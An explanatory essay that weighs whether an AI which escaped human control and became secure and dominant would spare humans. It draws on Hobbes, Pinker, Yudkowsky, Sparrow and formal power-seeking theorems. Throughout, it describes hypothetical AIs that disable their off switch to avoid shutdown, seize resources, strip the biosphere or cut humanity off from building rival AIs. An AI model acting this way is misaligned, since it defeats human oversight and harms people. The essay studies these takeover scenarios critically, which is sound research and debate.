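# Would a secure and dominant AI become benign toward weaker humans?

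## What the claim says and which motives for harm it covers

Some people think that an artificial intelligence (AI) that had escaped human control would be harmless if it were powerful enough. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI could become far stronger than humanity. Such an AI would have nothing to fear from people and so no need to hurt them, they argue, and it would leave them alone or even look after them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects a version he describes as common among "e/accs", who want AI development to run as fast as possible. They argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will not bother with the Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Yudkowsky founded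 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now works on the dangers of such systems.

The claim is a response to worries about misaligned AI. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended, even if it isn't malicious. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the danger as a machine that becomes incredibly good at achieving something other than what people want. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain effectively all power against human wishes.

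The usual explanation for why a system with a harmless-sounding goal would want power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival and resources. MIRI's *New paper: "Formalizing convergent instrumental goals"* credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the name to Bostrom. Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Several researchers have tried to turn the thesis into theorems, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) questions how much those theorems establish.

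An AI that took over would be dominant, meaning that it could impose its will on everyone else and they could neither resist nor punish it. It would not necessarily be secure, which requires that nothing seriously threatens its survival or power. After it defeated humanity, a second AI might still threaten it.

### The argument and the word "need"

Written out, the claim is a short argument:

1. The strong harm the weak only when they need to.
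2. A secure and dominant agent does not need to.
3. So a secure and dominant agent does not harm the weak.

The logic is fine, but "need" can mean at least three things. An agent may need to harm the weak because they threaten it. It may need to harm them to get something they have, such as their land, their labour or the materials they live on. Or it may be pursuing a project that happens to hurt them, and need to go on hurting them because stopping would mean giving something up.

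Security, by definition, removes threats but no other motive for harm. If "need" covers only threats, a secure agent has no need to harm the weak, but the premise that the strong harm the weak only when they need to is then false. Humans do not fear chimpanzees, yet both chimpanzee species are endangered because humans want land and wood, as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares point out in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If "need" also covers gain and convenience, the premise becomes believable again, but the argument must then show that a dominant AI would have nothing to gain from humans and nothing to lose by sparing them, neither of which follows from its being secure.

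Harm as a side effect is the easiest of these to overlook. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an example, which he dismisses: an AI with the goal of keeping the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. The AI has nothing against the town and wants nothing from it, but saving it would have meant letting the water level change. An indifferent agent, one whose goals give no weight either way to what happens to humans, would not make even a small sacrifice to spare them. The sacrifice being small helps only if the agent cares a little. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that leaving humans alone would not require a large sacrifice from a superintelligence, but reply that it would require some.

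An AI with plenty of resources elsewhere may still gain by taking those on Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that an AI can harvest both the sun and the living things on Earth. An indifferent agent would consider only whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract.

The claim is about AIs that are already secure, so it doesn't cover harm an AI does to become secure. Soares notes that a humanity which has built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real rival even if humans are not. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page by Yudkowsky and Soares on the book's website, lists two ways the AI could deal with this threat. It could permanently remove humanity's ability to build competitors, or it could get so far ahead that no later competitor could even inconvenience it. An AI that did the first would have done something drastic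 to people before the claim began to apply, and at most the claim implies that it would then treat any people who were left well.

### Fear, gain and glory

The list of motives is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three principal causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, which makes men attack for gain; diffidence (distrust), for safety; and glory, for reputation. In Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys defend their empire by citing nearly the same three motives, which they call fear, honour and interest.

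Hobbes and Thucydides both came close to this claim. Hobbes thought it reasonable for a frightened man to master everyone he could until he saw no other power great enough to endanger him. Conquest driven by fear would therefore stop at dominance. But Hobbes adds that some men enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys say that fear first drove them to build up their empire, and that honour and interest came in later. By then most of their subjects hated them, and they no longer thought it safe to give up the empire. This precedent counts against expecting harm to end when its first cause does, though the evidence is only a speech in a history.

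Hobbes and Thucydides were explaining why people attack each other, so neither lists indifference, which can cause harm without an attack, as when nobody bothers to prevent a flood. Indifference may matter more than either fear or gain for an agent able to rebuild a planet, so all three motives need to be tracked.

Honour is partly a form of fear. A king who hangs a man for an insult, to deter others, is protecting himself, and a king who is really secure has no need to do this. The rest of honour is a desire for submission, admiration or, in the worst case, other people's pain. Here the agent wants the harm itself, so cruelty belongs with gain rather than fear. Security does nothing to reduce this desire, and may well make the agent more likely to act on it by removing the risk of punishment.

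### Who expects a dominant AI to be harmless

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that an AI would have no inborn desire to dominate. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from elsewhere. In his view, despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped human brains, and AI has no such history. This is a good argument against an inborn lust for power but a weak one against harm, since an AI without inborn aggression would also lack inborn kindness, and Russell's coffee robot could do harm without any lust for power.

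Pinker does address side effects, in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. An AI clever enough to rewire brains, he argues, would not be so stupid as to wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding of what people asked for. That may be so. But misunderstanding is only one way to flood a town. An AI could understand perfectly well that people would rather not drown and still give that no weight, and it was Pinker who told us not to confuse an agent's beliefs with its desires. (He also expected slow progress and plenty of time for corrections. That forecast has aged badly, but the point about motives does not depend on it.)

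Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that AI developers are more like dog breeders than like blind natural selection. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, while breeders who punish biting get friendly dogs. The essay also reports the contrary view of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks that competition between companies and between armies already amounts to natural selection among AIs. The essay counts animals as domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and as feral if they escape that control. A dominant AI would have escaped it, so humans could only hope that the friendliness bred into it would last.

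The physicist Frank Tipler comes closest to making the claim in its pure form. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) argues that AIs will have no reason for violence, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into. He expects them to leave for good, much as most of humanity left the Rift Valley. This argument addresses harm done for gain, the motive on which the claim most needs support. Yet in the same short essay Tipler suggests that AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart, and he gives no reason why they would stop short of the Earth. He does give one in an earlier paper, *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), where he holds that science and rationality contain an ethical system that would prevent AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. On that view,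 human safety depends on ethics rather than on the size of the universe.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock gives a more recent version of the claim in a 2026 book. In an extract, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he says that AI does best in a cold vacuum, does badly around water and has no reason to compete for a wet planet. He adds that humans are useful to AI, since they already work long hours to build its chips and power stations. Usefulness is a reason to keep people alive only while it lasts, and it is a poor reason to keep them free. Stock also describes how an AI that tired of its servants could make them wholly dependent on it over a century, then switch itself off and wait for them to starve. He does not expect this to happen, but he calls it trivial to do.

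Others expect intelligence itself to bring good conduct. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall argues that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter, and that AIs will take this further. He says cheating helps only in the short run, and a long-lived machine has reason to consider the long run. Hall also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic result that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose you make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour and your neighbour makes one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, he makes eight doohickeys, and you swap twelve widgets for all eight. Making the same goods alone would have taken you half an hour longer and him four hours longer.

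The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that you cannot simply take the doohickeys or the neighbour's workshop. Hall sees a similar difficulty, conceding that AIs could differ in ability far more than humans do and that this could remove the pressure towards reciprocity. An AI dominating humans would be an extreme case of such a difference.

In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, the AI theorist Mark Waser (2014) recalls his earlier argument that any AI with enough foresight will show concern for others, because those who do not soon find others joining forces against them. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had responded in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk by Fox as saying that benevolence as a means to an end depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and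 reward.

This exchange matters because it shows that security could also make an AI less benign. Security removes a reason to attack the weak, but it also removes the fear of retaliation, which is a reason to treat them well. Which effect is larger depends on whether fear was leading the agent to harm people or to spare them, and we can't tell that just from knowing that the agent is secure. Waser still believes that the advantages of diversity will *eventually* make sociability the stronger drive, whether or not the AI faces a threat. But he admits that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. He would rather build in moral emotions that the AI cannot edit, along with a rule that no AI will want to be without peer, so an AI that obeyed the rule would not want to be dominant.

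### Who denies it

Russell calls the opposing view the "gorilla problem". He writes that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now wish they had not. The comparison suits the claim unusually well, since humans are both dominant over gorillas and secure from them. Human Progress objects that humans are products of natural selection and AIs are not. This objection would be strong if gorillas suffered mainly from human aggression, but it doesn't apply to the extent that they suffer, like chimpanzees, because people want the land for something else.

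Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes both an AI that comes to see people as a threat or a nuisance and one that uses them as raw material for paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly emphasize indifference. They argue that an AI would care about many strange things, and that keeping humans happy, alive and free would not be the best way to get any of them. None of the three denies that a superintelligence could care about people, but they all deny that power would make it care.

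At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He proposed that developers give these systems something like a mother's care for her baby. A mother is secure against her baby and entirely dominant over it, but the baby is safe because she cares about it.

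Hinton has not softened his view since. In September, Ma (2026) quoted him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as saying that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. In October he asked whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. There is some reason to hope it would, because an AI that cared about people would see that rewriting itself to stop caring would be bad for them. By the same reasoning, an AI that did not care about people to begin with would have no motive to start.

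### Alive, well off, free

People may mean different things when they call a future AI "benign". At minimum, they mean that humans stay alive. A fuller meaning is that humans are also not exploited and have the means to live well. The most demanding meaning is that humans are free. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that humans could not be free under a dominant AI, however kind it was.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow then draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to track the other's interests or opinions. Having this capacity is enough, so a benevolent dictator who never gives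 a bad order still dominates his subjects, as kind owners dominate their pets.

Sparrow thinks a friendly AI could not escape this by consulting people and doing only what they decide, because power is compatible with freedom only when the people under it can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even an AI that was certain never to want to harm people would still have the power to do so. To leave people free, an AI would have to be unable to act against them, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit.

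If Sparrow is right, humans under a dominant AI are unfree by definition, however it behaves. The rival idea of negative liberty holds that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, which leaves open whether humans would be free under such an AI. But even on this view, it would be interfering if it kept itself secure by forbidding humans to build another AI.

Survival and welfare still matter. Sparrow's argument has force as advice to people who can still decide not to build a superintelligence. Once one existed, the difference between extinction and comfortable dependence would be enormous. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But he questions how comfortable the dependence would be, because people who know they are at another's mercy spend their time trying to please whoever has power over them, and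 find it hard to make plans.

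## Formal models of an agent that does not care about people

For a secure AI, the most important claim of instrumental convergence is that agents tend to acquire resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, counted this among the convergent means he called "drives", which are tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's application of the idea to an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom wrote that such an AI would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. He added that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. A secure AI would have no need to eliminate humans as threats, but its reason to use them as resources would remain.

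Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly in words, so one could still reply that a powerful agent would go elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to test such replies.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step the agent chooses one action for every region. Some actions need resources, which the agent keeps in a common pool and can assign to any region, and some actions produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, such as energy, matter or a machine. After a finite number of steps the agent halts, and only the final state of the universe counts. Its utility is a sum over the regions:

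U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total value.

An agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same number whatever happens there. It acts in that region only for the sake of other regions. A "cheap lunch" in region *i* is a course of action that gives back the resources it uses and eventually yields new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

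Their Theorem 2 concerns an indifferent agent. Let u be the best total it can reach in the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose region *i* offers a cheap lunch that the agent can afford, and that the proceeds would pay for some plan b in the other regions with

U(b) > u

Then every optimal plan takes something from region *i*, because an agent that takes nothing gets at most u + Uᵢ, where Uᵢ is a constant. An agent that takes the lunch and follows b gets U(b) + Uᵢ, which is more.

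Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region, up to a point. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and the worst state of region *i* in the agent's eyes. The agent still takes something whenever

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

so its concern for the region protects the region only if that concern is at least as large as the gain elsewhere.

The theorems show that the best plan takes something from the region, but not that it takes everything or that anybody suffers. For example, putting solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy them. Only the worked example shows an agent stripping a region bare.

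### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose humans live in a region of four bits to which the agent gives no weight, and there is one other region, with four 0s and a weight of one. If the agent burns the four human bits, it gets enough energy to turn all four 0s into 1s, and it scores 4. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to get its energy from the other region. It can then do no better than burn two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s, which scores 2. Sparing the humans therefore lowers its score by 2, and an agent indifferent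 to them has no reason to spare them.

Now suppose that the agent values finding the human region intact at v. Sparing the humans is then worth 2 + v and using their region is worth 4, so the agent prefers to spare them only if v is more than 2. In the notation of Theorem 3, u is 2, U(b) is 4 and Δu is v.

An agent can value what happens in the human region and still destroy what the people there value. Suppose the agent values 1s in that region as much as 1s elsewhere, and the humans have arranged their four bits as 1010 because that is how they like to live. The universe now contains six 0s. The agent's best plan is to burn three of them and flip the other three to 1s. Both of the humans' 0s disappear whichever three it burns. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that an agent that values 1s in a region will leave at most one 0 there.

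### What security changes

The agent in the Bit Universe is secure and dominant from the start because nobody can fight back, but it still burns the human region. Testing how security affects its behavior would require adding an enemy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not do.

In the first case, the humans are dangerous, and guarding against them takes two units of energy for as long as they are there. An agent that spares them burns three of its own 0s, uses two units on guards and flips the last 0, for a score of 1. If it burns their region, it needs no guards and scores 4. In the second case, the enemy is a rival AI somewhere else, and defence takes two units whatever happens to the humans.

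| Situation | Score if it uses the human region | Score if it spares it | Cost of sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enemies | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Humans are a threat | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A rival elsewhere is a threat | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When humans stop being a threat, the agent's loss from sparing them falls from 3 to 2. If it values them at between 2 and 3, it would have destroyed them when they were a threat but spares them now. If it values them at less than 2, it destroys them in either case.

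Defeating the rival doesn't reduce what the agent gives up by sparing the humans. The agent keeps the energy it used for defence, but burning another bit is worth as much to it as before. The exception is a rival so dangerous that defence takes more energy than the agent's own region can supply, say five units. The agent must then burn human bits or perish, even if it is rather fond of the humans, and defeating the rival would let it spare them. So security can make an agent benign only if it already cares enough about people.

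### Why "there is far more elsewhere" is no answer

Tipler's argument that AIs will have the whole universe to expand into can be tested in the Bit Universe by giving the agent 1,000 0s of its own instead of four. It then ends with 500 1s if it leaves the humans alone and 502 if it burns their region. Sparing them still loses the agent two 1s, but that loss has fallen from half of its total to about 0.4 per cent. An agent that gave people a modest weight might well accept that loss, but an indifferent agent would not, since the theorem depends only on whether there is a gain and not on how large it is.

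Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that an agent can harvest space and strip the Earth as well, a point Soares also makes elsewhere. The agent would hold back only if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They find this hard to believe, because humans, with much poorer technology, have long extracted more resources from the biosphere than they used in doing so. Likewise, the agent would trade with people only while trading brought in more resources than taking.

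Acquiring more options helps an agent only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options cannot lower the best result an agent can expect, as long as getting them has no drawbacks and the agent keeps all its old ones. It also stresses that acquiring them in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. A dominant agent need not worry much about the response, but acquisition would still take time and change the environment.

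The model's agent acts in every region at once, so work in one region never delays work in another. A real agent with a limited number of machines would have to decide where to send them first, and might leave a region with few resources for later. This would not help humans, because the agent would start on Earth.

In another respect, the model understates the danger to people. Regions affect each other only through the common pool of resources, so heat, smoke and floodwater never cross a border. The agent can hurt people by taking what they have, but it can't hurt them by accident, as in Pinker's example of the flooded town. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a less direct route to harm in a model of two growing populations. As AIs multiply, the human effort that keeps them aligned is spread over more and more of them, until alignment disappears. If AIs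 can also outgrow humans without that effort, then under the model's other assumptions the human population falls to zero.

### Agents that can have enough

The agent in the Bit Universe values each additional 1 in a region as much as the last, and it wants more energy until there are no 0s left to flip. One objection is that a real AI might want less.

An agent has less reason to seek more if it values each addition less than the one before. In his 2024 paper on power-seeking theorems, Thorstad lists bounded utility among several devices that would make it less attractive to rob one region for another. Suppose the agent values *n* 1s at 1 − 1/(n + 1), which rises with every 1 but never reaches 1. When it has four 0s of its own, burning the human region raises its utility from about 0.67 to 0.8. When it has 1,000, burning the human region adds only about 0.000008, so an agent that valued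 the humans at even 0.00001 would spare them. This is the best case for Tipler's optimism, but it requires an agent that already has plenty of resources and cares a little about humans. An agent that did not care at all would still burn the region for the small gain.

Another way is to have a goal that the agent can finish. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no need to hoard resources or repurpose your atoms, and doing so would only delay the milk. Theorem 2 does not apply to limited goals of this kind. If the agent in the Bit Universe wants only two 1s, it can get them without touching the human region, so it gains nothing by taking from that region. A weaker result, Theorem 1, still applies, so at least one of the agent's equally good plans takes something from the region. Another of those plans leaves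 the region alone, and whether the humans survive depends on how the agent chooses between them.

Uncertainty can give an otherwise indifferent agent a reason to harm humans. Suppose that each attempt to flip a bit fails one time in ten and still uses up the energy. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has energy for only two attempts, and both succeed 81 per cent of the time. If it burns their four bits, it has energy for at least four attempts, and the chance of two successes rises above 99 per cent. An agent that tries to be as sure as possible of achieving a modest goal therefore behaves much like one with an immodest goal, and the milk robot is safe largely because it has to finish quickly.

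An agent might also stop looking once it has found a plan that is good enough, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the idea promising but not obviously safe. One good-enough plan is to build a second agent that maximises, and the first agent's goal does not rule this out.

They also concede that nobody can maximise expected utility in a realistic environment, since that would take something close to omniscience. Their model shows what an approximate maximiser would do if it could work out how, but does not predict what any particular program will work out. Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, partly addresses this limitation. It proves that a tendency to seek power appears under many decision procedures besides the optimal one, provided that changing the procedure's settings can redirect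 it from one outcome to another. The more power there is to gain, the larger the share of settings that lead the agent to seek it.

Whether advanced AIs will resemble maximisers even roughly is an open question. Omohundro thought that systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions. The usual argument is that any other kind of agent can be led into sure losses, and that training would eliminate such agents. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected utility maximisation for the sake of the mathematics but says he is sceptical of this argument for it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the frightening scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas having many values keeps an intelligence adaptable. That may be right, but having many values helps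 people mainly by making it more likely that one of those values concerns them. A utility function can add up a hundred different goals, and Theorem 2 still holds if none of them concerns people.

### How many goals lead to taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that is indifferent to people and work out what it would do. They do not show that AIs are likely to be indifferent. Other researchers have proved theorems about what agents would do if we knew nothing about their goals, and have reached quite different conclusions.

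Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, when it discounts later rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

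In their results, "most" refers to the versions of any reward function made by shuffling its rewards among the states. If one choice offers a copy of every option that another offers, plus others, then more of these versions favour the choice with more options. Being switched off leaves almost no options, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that shuffled goals tell us much about real ones. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that you nearly became that person. Thorstad also proposes replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward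 functions favour going there to count sheep forever. A sensible agent would presumably see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to how the agent will respond to being switched off.

These are good objections to treating the theorem as a forecast. A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns gaining and keeping options, and a dominant agent already has nearly all of them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

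Gallow finds even less convergence. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with random desires about complete ways the world could go, including how she gets there. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more acts to choose from, or a series of choices, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or surviving. For example, if surviving a round of Russian roulette brings a further choice while the safe option ends the game, Sia leans towards roulette. An act can also be unlikely even when a bias favours it, just as people asked for a number up to a billion favour round ones but few will say 500,000,000. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that existential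 catastrophe is the default outcome.

Sia has no taste for resources, while the agent in the Bit Universe always wants more, because the two models make different assumptions about what the agent desires. Sia's random desires cover the act of taking resources, so she is as likely to hate burning the human region as to love it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent no desire either way about what happens to that region, so it considers only the resources it can gain there. Which model is closer to a future AI depends on how that AI is trained, and neither proof can settle that. Even random desires aren't very reassuring, because few of the many possible strong preferences about the Earth involve people living well on it.

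Gallow also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but it is not worth the time or the risk of failure. This argument is strong for an AI that is still weak, but a dominant AI faces much less risk because nobody can make its attempt fail. Gallow would answer that a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, and that we cannot know what that is by reasoning alone. That is fair, but it means that the agent is restrained by a desire rather than by its security.

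Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney therefore thinks the convergence thesis contains some truth. But one real option rarely includes everything another offers, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

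For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster will choose the first option, because it can rule the disaster out, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

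The claim that a secure AI would become benign comes closest to being true for the easy-to-please agent. It wants power mostly for protection against a few bad outcomes, and once it has that protection, it gains little by taking more power. The hard-to-please agent still wants control after it is safe. We do not know which agent a future AI would resemble.

Tarsney notes that the results predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because such power is better than almost any alternative for achieving almost any goal. They may predict little in a world of many rivals, where agents must give up a lot to seek power and none gets very much of it. The results also don't establish how much one agent's power comes at the expense of others. For example, friends sharing a pizza each have absolute power over it if they are so accommodating that anyone who asks for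 mushrooms gets them. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive once agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

Thorstad himself objects that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than any of these theorems provides. Even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it, or that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Most people find money useful, but few of them would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests for convergent behaviour at successive stages in the training of a language model. It argues that criticisms like Thorstad's do not remove the worry, but change what its supporters have to show by experiment.

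The critics and the modellers hardly disagree, though, about the agent that does not care about people. Thorstad finds the theorems about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares such an agent to a man who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The objection is that designers choose the weight on the human region and could make it large, in which case the agent would bring resources into that region. They might be able to, but this would help the humans only if the weight were on what they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either giving an AI the right goals for the places where people live or not building powerful maximisers.

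## What it would cost a dominant AI to spare humans

To spare humans, a dominant AI would have to give up the share of its total resources needed to keep them alive and their habitat livable. In the Bit Universe model, an agent with few resources of its own lost half its score by sparing the humans, while an agent with plenty lost about 0.4 per cent. An AI with access to the stars would lose far less. People who disagree about most other things in this debate agree that the share is minute, but they disagree about whether that makes anyone safer.

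### The sunlight that falls on Earth

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately. Unless it leaves a gap, the Earth freezes. The gap costs the AI whatever sunlight the Earth would have received, and two lengths are enough to work that out. The Earth has a radius R, so it blocks the light crossing a disc of area πR². At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

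πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at about 6.4 million metres and d at about 150 billion metres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky converts this share into money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault does not send strangers $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he went broke, he would pay for fewer than three billion things, out of far more that he could pay for. He could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his having $170 billion.

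This argument is right about an agent that doesn't care about humans. But if keeping eight billion people alive cost $77, Arnault would surely pay it, and so would most people with far less money, because they care at least a little. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI would care a little too.

Yudkowsky argues that to buy the sunlight instead, humans would have to use it to make something the AI wanted, and make it more efficiently than the AI could with the same sunlight. Hall's appeal to comparative advantage omits this condition. Trade can benefit both sides when both are going to exist anyway, but it does not follow that each side produces enough to justify the resources needed to keep it alive. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but the work many of them did was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

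The gap would also take some engineering. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth. A gap in them would not stay lined up with the planet unless the AI kept it there. The collectors would also give off infrared heat, which could cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

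People need much less energy than the Earth receives from the sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight falling on the planet. Growing food and heating shelters would take far more, but even a thousand times as much would be only about half a per cent of that sunlight. An AI that wanted to keep people alive, and had no interest in forests or oceans, could supply this energy itself without leaving a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth.

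### Why delay costs more

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies the risks from misaligned AI, both think that an AI sparing humans would give up less by leaving them sunlight than by delaying its own expansion. An AI that takes over starts out on Earth, so its first factories and power stations will be here, and so will their waste heat. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the AI could boil off the oceans as coolant and turn rock into space probes. To keep the planet livable, it would have to build more slowly at first or move its industry into space sooner than it otherwise would. Either choice would slightly delay everything it did afterwards.

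Delay matters to an ambitious AI because the expansion of the universe continually moves galaxies beyond the reach of any probe. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

The AI would lose more from the month's delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight, even though the fraction lost to the delay looks smaller than one part in 2.2 billion. The sunlight is a fraction of one star's output, while the delay loses the AI a fraction of every galaxy it could reach, and our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion stars.

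In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Greenblatt gives similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that AIs would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. The month is a guess, because nobody knows how fast an AI's industry would grow. But on Ord's figure, an AI would have to wait five years to lose a billionth, so it would lose less than that even if the delay were 50 months.

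Soares points to another gain, the energy stored in living things. From memory, he puts it at about ten times the energy that a day's sunlight brings to the same ground. The AI could burn it only once, and an AI that had already enclosed the Sun would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second, so Christiano seems right to call it a rounding error. The stored energy would be worth more to an AI that had not yet left the Earth.

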